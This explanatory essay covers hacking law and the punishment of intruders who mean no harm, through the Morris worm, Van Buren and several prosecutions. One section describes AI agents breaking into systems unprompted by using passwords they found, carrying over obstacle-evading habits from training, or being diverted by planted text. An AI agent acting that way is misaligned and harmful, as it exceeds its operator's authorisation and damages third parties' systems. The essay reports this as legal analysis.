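# Punishing harmless intent, from hacking prosecutions to liability for AI agents

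## Hacking laws, harmless intent and AI agents

Hacking laws make it a crime to enter a computer system without the owner's permission. Under most of them, a prosecutor must prove that the intruder knew they lacked permission, but not that they meant any harm. A curious student or a stranger trying to help can therefore commit the same offence as a thief. In 2026, AI programs also broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to enter. What are the benefits and drawbacks of punishing someone who means no harm but enters a system without permission, or runs a program that does?

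Intruders with harmless intent helped bring about the US and British hacking laws. Harmless intent here means having no wish to damage, steal or extort, whatever harm follows. By many accounts, according to *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), the main US statute traces back to the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a high-school student nearly starts a world war by getting into a military computer that he takes for a video game. Congress passed a first version in 1984 and rewrote it in 1986 as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Britain's law followed a real case. According to *The Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a Cyber Choices leaflet for young people, two hackers got into Prince Philip's electronic mailbox and explained that they had only wanted to show they could. Prosecutors used a forgery statute, the convictions were overturned on appeal, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse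 Act 1990 (CMA) to deal with unauthorised access itself.

### Unauthorised access

Unauthorised access means entering a computer system, or part of one, without permission. Someone who watches a friend type a password and later uses it to read the friend's messages has committed it. The nearest physical parallel is trespass. US legislatures began passing laws against unauthorised access in the late 1970s, after courts had struggled to fit computer misuse into the law of theft. By 2003, according to Kerr's *Cybercrime's Scope*, the federal government, all fifty states and more than forty foreign countries had such a law.

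There is a decent case for punishing entry alone. An owner who finds a stranger in the system cannot tell at first whether the stranger came to look or to steal, and has to pay someone to find out. People who mean well also break things. But the offence covers visitors whose findings the owner badly needs.

Its boundaries are also unclear. Kerr complained that nobody knew what it meant to "access" a computer or when access became unauthorised, and the CFAA still doesn't define "without authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared permission to a gate that is either up or down. A password counts as a gate, but the Court left open whether a written contract can be one too. Park and Albert (2024) note in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* that people have faced CFAA liability over things an engineer might call public, such as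 a misconfigured server that responds to anyone. A careful person can therefore be unsure, before acting, whether an act would break the law.

### What the accused had in mind

The "mental element" of a crime is what the accused must have intended, known or risked for the act to be criminal. The standard American terms for it come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted in 1962. The code has four grades of blame, with strict liability below them. Justice Elena Kagan illustrated the top three with examples of bad driving in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a Supreme Court case on gun sentencing.

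A person acts with intention when he wants the result, as when a driver steers at a neighbour he hates. He acts with knowledge when he does not want the result but is practically certain of it, as in Kagan's example of a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and keeps going, although he would have preferred the road clear. Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway, as when a driver texts at the wheel. Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. Someone who backs out of a driveway without a thought for the children on the pavement is negligent because he failed to notice a danger he should have noticed. For a crime, the Code requires a gross failure of this kind, but an ordinary one is usually enough in a private lawsuit. Under strict liability, a person is liable for the harm however much care he took. In many US states, the owner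 of a dog that bites a visitor has to pay, even if the fence was sound and the dog had never bitten anyone.

The law can require a different mental state for each part of a crime. People with harmless intent can be guilty of hacking because the law requires a highly culpable mental state for the access but a less culpable one, or none, for the harm. The most important offences are in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, which contains the CFAA, and in the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*.

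| Offence | What the accused must intend or know about the act | What the accused must intend or risk about harm | Longest usual sentence, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2), obtaining information | Intentional access | Nothing | 1 year |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C), causing damage and loss | Intentional access | Nothing, though damage and loss must follow | 1 year |
| CFAA (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intentional access | Recklessness | 5 years |
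| CFAA (a)(5)(A), intentional damage | Knowingly sending a program, code or command | Intention | 10 years |
| CMA section 1, unauthorised access | Intent to gain access, knowing it is unauthorised | Nothing | 2 years |
| CMA section 3, impairing a computer | Knowing the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness | 10 years |

The maximum sentence for (a)(2) rises to five years if the intruder acts for private gain, acts in aid of another crime or civil wrong, or takes information worth more than $5,000. Both statutes therefore take account of bad motives and carelessness, mostly by raising the penalty, but they do not excuse well-meaning intruders. Robert Morris, whose 1988 worm crashed computers he had not meant to harm, was an early example.

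### Prosecution and private lawsuits

In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can lead to a fine, a prison term and a criminal record. The state can also choose not to prosecute. A private lawsuit, which cannot lead to prison, is brought by the person who was harmed. That person asks the court for money or for an order that the defendant stop, and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

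The CFAA imposes both criminal and civil liability. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation may sue, usually only if the loss is at least $5,000 within a year. "Loss" includes the cost of responding to an intrusion and assessing the damage, so an intruder who alters nothing may still owe the owner for the investigation, although some courts have read the term more narrowly since *Van Buren*. The same subsection rules out suits over the negligent design of software, so a customer whose records leak can sue the intruder under the Act but not the firm whose careless code let the intruder in.

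The difference matters to anyone who hopes for leniency, because a prosecutor's promise to hold back does not bind a company with a grievance.

### Why reporting a flaw is risky

Under the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the policy in effect since May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline CFAA cases over good-faith research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. The accused cannot enforce the policy in court.

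Some people who mean no harm fall outside this definition. A student who browses a hospital's records out of curiosity, for example, is not testing anything and has taken no care to avoid disturbing anything. Calling the work research also does not protect someone who finds a security flaw and then demands money to keep quiet about it.

Researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, telling the owner first and publishing after the owner has had time to fix it. The delay keeps the flaw from attackers in the meantime, and the prospect of publication gives the owner a reason to act quickly. A government body sometimes acts as go-between, as *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) mentions.

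A useful report explains how the reporter found the flaw. If the reporter lacked permission, that explanation is close to a signed confession, because unauthorised access depends largely on what the accused knew, and the Justice Department's policy lists the defendant's own statements as one way to prove that knowledge. Although the reporter has helped the owner, he is much easier to find than an attacker who discovers the same flaw. The attacker has every reason not to tell the owner, hides his address and may live in a country that will not extradite him.

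In the experience of Park and Albert, organisations with mature security teams seldom threaten to sue researchers, because they understand that threats reduce later reports. Large organisations without that expertise are more inclined to send a lawyer's letter. A few owners may sue even when they expect to lose money, hoping to discourage others. Xiao and Sellars (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, judge that researchers now understand the legal risks better and that some of those risks have shrunk considerably. That modest claim seems fair for the United States, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* describes researchers who still face legal and reputational attacks, including some who work on AI products.

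### Deterrence and the chilling effect

Fear of a penalty has a deterrent effect when it leads people to give up forbidden conduct, and a chilling effect when it leads them to give up lawful or useful activity. One statute, or even one prosecution, can have both effects, and a legislature cannot deter forbidden conduct without also discouraging some lawful or useful activity.

Whether a penalty deters thieves more than researchers depends on who expects to suffer it. Roughly, a person weighs the gain from an act against the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Suppose a hacking case costs the accused $100,000 in fines, fees and lost work. A thief who hides well and runs a one-in-a-thousand risk expects to lose $100 and stands to gain many thousands. A researcher who signs her report and runs a one-in-fifty risk expects to lose $2,000 and stands to gain a thank-you note and perhaps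 a small reward. Doubling the penalty adds $100 to the thief's expected loss and $2,000 to hers. These figures are invented, and the result would reverse if prosecutors and owners reliably left researchers alone. But they show why the choice of whom to pursue can matter more than the length of the sentence.

Fear of the law can also stop research inside an institution, with no prosecutor involved. Park and Albert observe that universities and other employers often avoid legal risk even where a research practice is common and probably lawful, partly because their lawyers know little about security research.

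Deterrence works differently on people who mean no harm, because they have no wish to do damage that a penalty could discourage. A penalty can make them take more care, which is what lawmakers want, but it can also keep them away from the activity altogether or lead them to say nothing when something goes wrong. The Justice Department's policy treats a new area of criminal activity or a novel technique as a reason for a stronger deterrent. This is sensible against criminals but awkward for experimenters, who tend to work in new areas and try new techniques.

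### AI agents, developers and operators

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on computers with little or no supervision. Most agents combine a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, with ordinary software that connects it to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model receives a goal and proposes an action, and the software carries out the action and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action, and this cycle may repeat hundreds of times.

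The developer is the company that builds the model or agent. The operator is the company or private user that sets an agent to work, such as a shop that rents one to keep its website up to date or a student who sends one to find a cheap flight. A company that tests its own agents is both developer and operator.

An agent can do things nobody asked for because its instructions name a result without specifying how to reach it. Suppose an operator tells an agent to collect a supplier's prices, and the price list turns out to be behind a login page. If the agent has come across a password in a shared file, it can finish the job by using it, though the operator neither told it to break in nor told it not to. Developers shape an agent's behaviour by rewarding success at large numbers of tasks rather than by writing it line by line, and a habit of getting round obstacles that earned rewards in training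 can persist when the obstacle is someone else's security. Text the agent reads while working can also divert it, and a stranger may have planted that text for this purpose. Because an agent may take hundreds of steps with no one watching each of them, the operator may learn of the break-in from the victim.

The mental elements of criminal offences fit AI agents badly. Under the CFAA a "person" is an individual, a firm or some other legal entity. A program is none of these, so a court has to look for intention or knowledge in the developer or the operator. An operator who had seen the agent bypass security controls before and deployed it anyway looks reckless, and one who never checked looks negligent. Yet the CFAA's recklessness offence applies only to someone who has already accessed a computer intentionally, and section 1 of the CMA requires that the accused knew the access was unauthorised.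 An operator whose agent broke into a system unprompted may have had neither that intention nor that knowledge.

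## The Morris worm and the rule that intent to harm need not be proved

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, set out to show how badly protected the computers on the internet were. He wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, which used several security flaws he had found. He released it on 2 November, and soon computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres were crashing. His appeal produced an early and influential ruling on whether prosecutors must prove that an intruder intended the damage he caused.

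### The one-in-seven rule

According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's opinion in his appeal, Morris designed the worm to take up little of a computer's time so that it would go unnoticed. He also made it hard to detect and read, so that other programmers could not easily remove it. The worm could break into computers in four ways. It could exploit an error in Sendmail, a program that transferred email, or in "finger", a program that gave out limited information about a computer's users. It could use a feature that let a user with privileges on one computer use another without a password. It could also guess passwords by rapidly trying many combinations.

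Several copies on one computer would slow the machine, and enough of them would crash it. The worm therefore checked each new computer for an existing copy and normally copied itself across only if the reply was "no". Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them give a false "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He expected the surplus copies to disappear, because each copy stopped running when someone shut the computer down, which usually happened every week or two.

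That plan worked only if each copy produced, on average, less than one extra copy before the next shutdown. Under the one-in-seven rule, this meant that a copy had to meet, on average, fewer than seven infected computers in a week or two. At a hypothetical rate of one an hour, the number of copies would grow by a seventh each hour, and one copy would become about 25 within a day. Morris underestimated how often computers would receive the query, and the worm multiplied far faster than he had planned. Nothing in the opinion suggests that he first tried it on a few isolated machines, where the mistake would have shown up quickly.

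Morris soon saw that something had gone wrong and contacted a friend at Harvard. They sent an anonymous message over the network telling programmers how to kill the worm and keep it from coming back, but network congestion delayed the message until it was too late. A telephone call would have avoided the congestion, though it would have been harder to make anonymously. Morris had already tried to hide his role by releasing the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

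By the opinion's estimates, dealing with the worm cost each affected site from $200 to more than $53,000. A jury found Morris guilty. In May 1990 the trial judge sentenced him to three years of probation, a $10,050 fine, and 400 hours of community service, and ordered him to pay for his own supervision.

### What "intentionally" applied to

The jury convicted Morris under a provision of the CFAA then numbered (a)(5)(A). It covered anyone who intentionally accessed a "Federal interest computer" without authorisation, damaged information in it or prevented its authorised use, and so caused a loss of at least $1,000 within a year. Federal interest computers included government and bank computers, as well as computers in different states used in the same offence. "Intentionally" appeared only once, in front of "accesses". Morris argued that it also applied to the damage, so the government had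 to prove he meant to stop people using their computers. The trial judge had applied it only to the access.

The government first argued that "intentionally" applied only to access, because a comma separated the words about access from the words about damage. The trial judge had found the text clear enough to settle the question, but the appeals judges disagreed. Courts had often applied a word such as "knowingly" at the start of an offence to later phrases, regardless of commas, and the Supreme Court had read a food-stamp law that way in 1985. The appeals judges therefore turned to the history of the provision.

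Under the 1984 version, an offender had to "knowingly" access a computer and then "knowingly" use, modify, destroy or disclose information in it, or prevent its authorised use. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" and applied the word only to the access. The government inferred that Congress had deliberately dropped the mental-state requirement for the damage, because it had kept a double requirement elsewhere in the same section.

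Morris argued that Congress had to mention two mental states in those other provisions because the two were different. The espionage offence, for example, combined knowing access with an intent that the information be used against the United States, or reason to believe it would be. Where Congress wanted the same state of mind throughout, he said, one word was enough. The judges called this explanation plausible but pointed out that the 1984 version had used the same word twice, so Congress had evidently not thought one mention enough then.

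Both sides also relied on the committee reports on the 1986 bill. Two passages favoured Morris: the Senate committee said the new provision was aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" other people's data, and the House committee called it a "malicious damage" felony that required intent. The government pointed out that the Senate committee had preferred "intentionally" to "knowingly" to protect people who got into someone else's files by mistake, a concern about access alone. The judges dismissed the passages that helped Morris as "isolated language" and held that the government had to prove intent only for the access.

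### Was the ruling right?

Morris had a stronger argument than the court's phrase "isolated language" suggests. Both committees were describing the provision that the jury had applied to him, and few people would call an accidental crash malicious damage. American courts also have a rule, called lenity, that they should read a criminal statute in the accused's favour if it remains ambiguous after every other aid to interpretation. The judges found the text unclear enough to consult its legislative history, which supported both readings, but their opinion does not mention lenity.

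The judges only touched on the government's best argument. The 1984 version covered insiders, people who had permission to use a computer but used it for a purpose outside that permission. An employee can easily delete a file by accident, so it made sense to require that insiders know what they were doing to the data. In 1986 Congress aimed the new offence at outsiders, who have less claim to that protection because they have already done something wrong by breaking in. On this view, Congress left out the second "knowingly" because the new offence did not cover the people who needed it.

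Criminal law often treats a deliberate wrong more severely when it turns out worse than the wrongdoer planned. A man who throws one punch in a bar may face a manslaughter charge if the victim falls and dies. Congress had structured the CFAA similarly, with a lesser offence for trespass on federal computers and a felony (a crime punishable by more than a year in prison) for a trespasser who also caused loss. The judges probably read the provision correctly.

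But under their reading, much depended on luck. If Morris had chosen one in seven thousand instead of one in seven, he would have broken into the same computers with the same purpose, but the sites might have had far less to repair.

In *United States v. Sablan* (1996), as Kerr notes, another federal appeals court also rejected the argument that the government had to prove intent to damage the victim's computer. The Supreme Court declined to review Morris's conviction, but it turns down most appeals without expressing any opinion on them. *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated?*, an article about American hacking laws, therefore reads too much into the refusal by treating it as a warning to anyone thinking of writing harmful software.

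### Whether Morris had permission

Morris also argued that he had not entered any computer "without authorisation". He had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, which were all on the internet, so he could use them to send email to other machines and look up their users. He said that he had at most exceeded his permission, and that the provision did not cover this.

The Second Circuit gave three reasons for rejecting this argument. First, someone with permission to use some computers can still be prosecuted for breaking into others, as when a Labor Department employee uses its computers to get into the FBI's. Second, Morris had not used Sendmail or finger for anything related to their intended function, because he neither sent mail nor looked anyone up. Third, the worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account, which alone makes it hard to see how he could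 have won on this point.

The judges also approved the trial judge's decision not to define "authorization" for the jury, reasoning that the word was in common use. Kerr objects that courts treated the term as self-explanatory. He traces the "intended function" test to computer users' social norms, under which a network's owner agrees to ordinary uses of a program but not to the exploitation of its flaws. The test is easy to apply to a worm but harder to apply to a researcher who sends a web server an unusual request to see how it responds.

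Kerr also asks whether Morris accessed computers once, when he released the worm, or again each time the worm copied itself. The answer is unclear. Morris accepted the government's theory that he had caused the worm to access many computers, so the judges never had to examine it. A similar question arises with AI agents that break into systems on their own.

### What Congress did next

In 1994 Congress moved closer to Morris's position by rewriting the damage offence so that the government had to prove that the accused had intended the damage or been reckless about it. For two years, an intruder who broke a system by accident could not be guilty of that offence.

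In 1996 Congress reversed course. The Senate Judiciary Committee said in *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996) that insiders should be guilty only of damage they intended, and outsiders of any damage they caused. For an outsider, it wrote, "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal." The committee thought a narrower rule would openly invite hackers to break in, knowing that they would commit no crime, however much damage they did, unless they did it intentionally or recklessly.

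The committee overstated the danger, because the same bill made it a crime to break into almost any networked computer and read what was there. A clumsy intruder would usually have been guilty of that offence anyway. The broader damage offence mattered mostly for intruders who, like Morris, obtained little or no information.

The committee also removed the word "adversely" from the CFAA's separate offence of trespassing on federal computers, because it suggested that such a trespass might be benign. The word might have helped harmless intruders, since the government had to show, for machines that it shared with others, that the trespass "adversely" affected its use of them.

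### The damage offences today

Section 1030(a)(5) now separates intended damage (A), reckless damage (B) and damage that an intruder merely causes (C). "Damage" means harm to the integrity or availability of data, software, systems or information. Altering a file counts, and so does making a website unavailable to customers for an hour.

The ten-year maximum for intended damage and the five-year maximum for reckless damage apply only if the offence caused one of six kinds of harm: a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, damage to ten or more computers within a year, interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, or damage to certain government computers. Otherwise, the maximum for a first offence is one year, the same as for accidental damage.

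Until 2008, a conviction for any of the three offences required proof of a harm from a shorter version of this list. The amendment notes in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* show that Congress then moved the list to the part of the statute that sets penalties. An intruder who accidentally does $50 worth of damage can now be guilty of a federal crime.

Under today's law, Morris would be guilty at least of causing damage and loss. Prosecutors would probably also charge him with recklessness, because he knew that multiple copies could crash a computer and deliberately allowed some to make the worm harder for programmers to block. Morris could reply that he had considered the danger and believed the shutdowns would prevent it, so he was careless about the numbers but did not knowingly run a serious risk. If a jury believed him, he would face at most one year in prison. Congress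 agreed with the Second Circuit that accidental damage by an intruder should be a crime, but it no longer treats a first offence of that kind as a felony.

### Counting the victim's costs

Since 2001 the CFAA has defined "loss" to include a victim's reasonable costs of responding to an offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. The money that universities spent on removing the worm would plainly count.

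The definition matters most when an intruder leaves nothing changed. In 1996 the Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of an intruder who alters a log-on program to copy users' passwords, collects them and then restores the program. The intruder has arguably damaged nothing, but every user has to choose a new password and the administrator has to secure the system again. The committee wanted the law to cover such a case, and those costs would count in a private lawsuit today. Since 2008, however, the offence of accidental damage has required both damage and loss, so a prosecutor using it would have to argue that stealing the passwords impaired the system's integrity.

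Counted this way, the loss depends partly on the victim's choices. A cautious hospital might spend $20,000 investigating a login that a small shop would handle by changing one password. The cost has to be reasonable, but people can disagree in good faith about how much investigation an intrusion warrants.

### Obtaining information, and *Van Buren*

Harmless intruders are more likely to fall under (a)(2), which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and so obtains information. In 1986 it protected only certain financial records. Congress extended it in 1996 to other computers used in interstate or foreign commerce, and the Senate committee explained that reading information counts as obtaining it. In 2021 the Supreme Court said that the provision applied to all information on every computer that connects to the internet.

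That remark comes from *Van Buren v. United States*, which Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* (2023) reprints. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked an acquaintance for a loan, and the acquaintance told the authorities. The FBI then had the acquaintance offer him about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login, knowing that his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access, and he received an 18-month prison sentence.

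The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Under the CFAA, a person exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to obtain information that he is "not entitled so to obtain". The government read these words to cover any limit on the circumstances of a search, including its purpose. The majority read "so" as referring only to the method of using a computer that the person has permission to use. An employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X therefore commits a crime under (a)(2) if she opens Folder X, but not if she opens Folder Y for a forbidden reason, though she may be sacked for that.

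The majority also worried that the government's reading would make a criminal of any employee who read the news on a work computer, since employers commonly allow staff to use computers only for business. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, relied on property law, under which permission to use someone else's things usually depends on the circumstances.

*Van Buren* protects people who have a login and break a rule about its use, but not people who guess a password. A police officer who sold a database search was therefore not guilty under the CFAA, while a student who guesses a password to look round a system out of curiosity may be. The officer's motive was much worse, but he was using access his department had given him.

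The opinion may also have made it harder to count an owner's costs as loss. The majority supported its reading by observing that the definitions of "damage" and "loss" focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A defendant who altered nothing can therefore argue that the cost of an owner's investigation does not count as loss. The owner can reply that Congress expressly included the cost of responding to an offence, and the owner's reading seems more natural.

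### The British offence

Parliament passed the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* in June 1990, about six weeks after Morris's sentence. Under section 1, a person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offence requires no damage or loss, and the person does not have to gain access. The intent does not have to concern a particular computer, so the offence would cover someone who releases a worm to enter whatever computers it finds.

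Under British law, access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control "access of the kind in question" and no consent to it from anyone who does. This wording seems to leave more room than *Van Buren* does for prosecuting an employee who misuses a valid login.

The CMA also has no equivalent of the American offence of causing damage unintentionally. Section 3, on impairing a computer, requires intention or recklessness. So does section 3ZA, which covers serious damage to such things as human welfare or national security and can bring a life sentence. An intruder who breaks something through mere carelessness is guilty only of the basic offence, but the maximum sentence for that is two years, twice the American maximum for a first offence of simply reading something.

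### One harmless login

Suppose a student guesses the password to a city library's staff system, reads one page of the rota, changes nothing and logs out. The library notices and pays a consultant $6,000 (40 hours at $150 an hour) to find out what happened.

| Provision | Does it apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2), obtaining information | Yes, up to 1 year | He read the rota. The five-year maximum does not apply, because he sought no gain, had no other wrong in mind and took nothing worth more than $5,000. |
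| CFAA (a)(3), trespass on a federal computer | No | The library belongs to a city. |
| CFAA (a)(4), fraud | No | He had no intent to defraud. |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A) and (B), intended or reckless damage | No | He impaired nothing. |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C), damage and loss | Probably not | The $6,000 is a loss, but there is no damage. |
| CFAA private lawsuit | Probably | The response cost is over $5,000, though he could cite *Van Buren* against counting it. |
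| CMA section 1, unauthorised access | Yes, up to 2 years | He knew that he had no permission. |
| CMA section 2, access with intent to commit a further offence | No | He had no further offence in mind. |
| CMA sections 3 and 3ZA, impairment and serious damage | No | He neither intended nor risked any. |

The table shows what a prosecutor or an owner could do, though many would do nothing. The result could also change considerably with the details. If the consultant had finished in 30 hours, the bill would have been $4,500, and the library could not have sued under the CFAA based on its costs alone.

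If the student's guess had failed, he would still have committed the British offence, because he would have made the computer check a password in the hope of getting in. In the United States he could face a charge of attempt, although Kerr describes convictions for it as very rare. Kerr also found that state courts disagreed on whether an unsuccessful guess counted as "access". The Washington Supreme Court held in 1993 that a man who repeatedly tried out a telephone company's access codes had accessed its computer. In 1996 the Kansas Supreme Court held that a man had not accessed a computer when the evidence showed only that he had reached a password prompt.

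Now suppose the student guesses many times, knowing that repeated failures may lock the account, and a librarian cannot log in for an afternoon. The lockout counts as damage because it impairs the system's availability, and he was reckless about it. If the clean-up costs $4,500 and no other listed harm follows, he faces at most a year in prison, but ten more hours of the consultant's time would raise the maximum to five years.

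## Prosecutions of people who meant no harm

Prosecutors have brought hacking, theft and burglary charges against people who said they were testing a system, exploring it or warning its owner. Of eleven well-known cases from 1993 to 2026, five involved someone who tested or explored a system without clear permission, and six involved someone who drew attention to a flaw. Some of these people were less innocent than their supporters claimed, and one was never charged.

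### Randal Schwartz and Intel's passwords

Randal Schwartz, a programmer, worked for Intel as an independent contractor from the late 1980s. The fullest account of his case is Deits's opinion in *State of Oregon v. Randal Lee Schwartz* (2001), which presents the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as appeal courts do after a guilty verdict. In 1992 Schwartz fell out with a systems administrator over an email problem and gave up his contract with Intel's supercomputer division, but he kept working for another part of the company. Intel disabled his passwords on the division's computers but overlooked one machine, Brillig.

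Twice in 1993 a colleague caught Schwartz running a "gate" program, which let him reach his Intel email from outside through the company's firewall. Schwartz thought he had made the programs safe, but he knew that company policy forbade them. After the second warning he moved the gate to another computer, found it too slow, and moved the gate to a computer named Brillig.

That autumn he downloaded Crack, a program that guesses passwords. It gave him the password of one of Brillig's authorised users, which he used to log in and copy the whole division's password file. He then recovered the passwords of more than 35 people, including the division's general manager. He apparently hoped to win back respect by showing that security had declined since he left. He realised he had "stepped out of my bounds", but he told nobody and went to California to teach a class. When he came back, he ran Crack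 again on a faster computer to get better figures for a report. An administrator noticed on 28 October 1993, and Intel decided the next day to call the police.

Oregon had an offence of plain unauthorised access, but prosecutors chose more serious ones. They charged Schwartz with altering computers without authorisation, because of the gates, and with two counts of using a computer to commit theft. A jury convicted him on all three counts.

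On appeal he argued that he had stolen nothing, since Intel still had every password. The judges answered that "take" can mean gaining control of something, and that the legislature had listed "proprietary information" among the things that can be stolen, even though several people can hold the same information at once. That is a fair reading of the statute, but it treats a man who copies passwords to prove a point the same as one who copies them to sell. The judges also refused to merge the two theft convictions, because he had weeks between the two runs of Crack to give up his criminal intent.

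The trial judge had ordered Schwartz to pay Intel about $70,000, according to *Schwartz Case Upheld on Appeal*, a post by RichardtheSmith on the forum Slashdot. The sum included $8,779.45 for outside lawyers. The appeal judges reversed the order because the trial judge had not let Schwartz ask whether Intel needed those lawyers, when its own legal department or the district attorney could have advised it more cheaply. They upheld the convictions. The case notes to the Oregon Legislature's *ORS 164.377* record that the state's Supreme Court declined to review them, and Schwartz had them expunged in 2007.

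Intel had good reason to call the police. Schwartz, a contractor who had quarrelled with the division and ignored two warnings, was secretly cracking its passwords, and its computers were used for work on nuclear weapons safety, among other things. His account of his motive would have been much easier to believe if he had sent someone his first set of results.

### Daniel Cuthbert and the tsunami appeal

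Daniel Cuthbert tested security for the bank ABN Amro in London. On 31 December 2004 he gave £30 through a website collecting for victims of the Asian tsunami. The site was slow, its graphics looked poor, and he never saw a page confirming the gift, so he worried that he had given his card details to a fake site. According to The Register's *Security pros savage Tsunami hacker verdict* (2005), he typed "../../../" into the address line, which on an unprotected site would have moved him up three directories. The server rejected the request, and he did nothing more.

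The attempt set off an alarm at BT, the telephone company that ran the site, and BT called the police. They found Cuthbert easily, because he had given his name and card number a few minutes earlier. They charged him under section 1 of the CMA, which then carried up to six months in prison. A BT witness said the attempt could not have affected the server even if nobody had noticed it, and the Crown accepted that he had no malicious motive.

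Peter Sommer, the expert witness for the defence, explained the decision to prosecute in *Computer Misuse Prosecutions*, an article for SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. Cuthbert panicked in his police interview and blamed a piece of his employer's testing equipment, then gave an accurate account when the officer pressed him. Sommer thought this first story had partly influenced the prosecutors, who may also have feared a fall in donations. Detective Inspector Chris Simpson, head of the Metropolitan Police's Computer Crime Unit, also cited the risk to donations in iTnews' *The Cuthbert conviction*. He said that any loss of confidence in the site, such as from the revealing of a vulnerability, would have seriously reduced them.

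Simpson's reason is weak, because Cuthbert had revealed nothing and found no vulnerability. The charge was more likely to worry donors. The Register reported that when police announced it in February 2005, the charity assured the public that giving online was still safe.

The judge, Quentin Purdy, found the case proved "with some considerable regret" (Oates, 2005, *Tsunami hacker convicted*). He held that unauthorised access is an offence even when the motive is praiseworthy. He fined Cuthbert £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs, but rejected an application for damages and agreed that Cuthbert had done no real harm, according to a report reposted on Information Security News. Cuthbert also lost his job when the police arrested him, which was a heavier loss than the fine and costs.

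Security experts disagreed about the verdict. Neil Barrett, a computer crime specialist, told The Register that professionals do try such things, but only with the system owners' permission. Sommer himself reported that some testers thought Cuthbert had chosen a poor way to spot a fake site. Looking up the site's owner would have told him more without any attempt to get past its security.

A month later, in a case with the same police officer and defence expert, another court read the CMA just as literally and cleared a youth who had sent more than five million emails to his former employer's mail server. He had been sacked and meant to cause damage, whereas the donor had been convicted despite causing none. The judge in the youth's case accepted that every email sent to a mail server is authorised, however many arrive. The High Court overturned that ruling in 2006.

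### Andrew Auernheimer and AT&T's iPad customers

In 2010 AT&T supplied mobile data to iPad owners in the United States. When a customer opened its login page, the server recognised the serial number of the iPad's SIM card and sent the browser to a web address containing that number. The page at that address already showed the customer's email address, so the customer only had to type the password.

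Daniel Spitler, a programmer in San Francisco, was trying to use an iPad SIM card in another device when he made his browser identify itself as an iPad's and changed one digit of the serial number in the web address. Someone else's email address appeared. According to the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2014), he then wrote an "account slurper" to try one serial number after another, and Andrew Auernheimer, whom he knew only from online chat rooms, helped him refine it. The program collected 114,000 email addresses in about four days.

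While the program was still collecting email addresses, Auernheimer emailed journalists. Some of them contacted AT&T, which fixed the fault immediately. He gave the list to a reporter at the website Gawker, which named some of the people on it but published only a few of the addresses, partly blacked out.

Federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged Andrew Auernheimer with identity fraud and conspiracy to violate the CFAA. They raised the maximum sentence from one year to five by alleging that he had obtained the information to further the New Jersey crime of accessing data without authorisation and then disclosing it. They thus counted the same access twice, as the federal offence and as part of the state offence that increased its penalty. A jury convicted him in 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison and ordered him to pay $73,162. On appeal, his lawyers objected that AT&T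 had spent the money on posting letters to customers.

The prosecutors did not believe Auernheimer meant well. In the Justice Department's *New York Man Sentenced To 41 Months In Prison*, Paul Fishman, the US attorney, called his claim to be improving security a "fiction" that he made up once he was in trouble. The department said online chats showed the two men trying to damage AT&T and promote their group, Goatse Security, and later discussing how to destroy evidence. The judge wanted to deter others, according to Daily Voice's *'Troll' who cracked 120,000 iPad accounts gets 41 months*, but seemed to give most weight to Auernheimer's attitude, including in interviews he had given since the verdict.

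Auernheimer is a doubtful example of harmless intent. A dozen email addresses would have proved the fault, but he collected more than a hundred thousand. He also went to the press while the program was still collecting them. But nothing in the opinion suggests that he sold the list or used it for fraud, and his publicity got the fault fixed within days.

The appeal judges overturned Auernheimer's conviction in April 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, New Jersey. He had worked in Arkansas and Spitler in California, and the servers were in Texas and Georgia. About 4,500 of the addresses belonged to people in New Jersey, but the offence of obtaining information covers only the intruder's acts, not their effects on the people whose data he gets. ABA Journal's *3rd Circuit frees email hacker 'weev'* reported that Auernheimer left prison the day of the ruling, after about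 a year.

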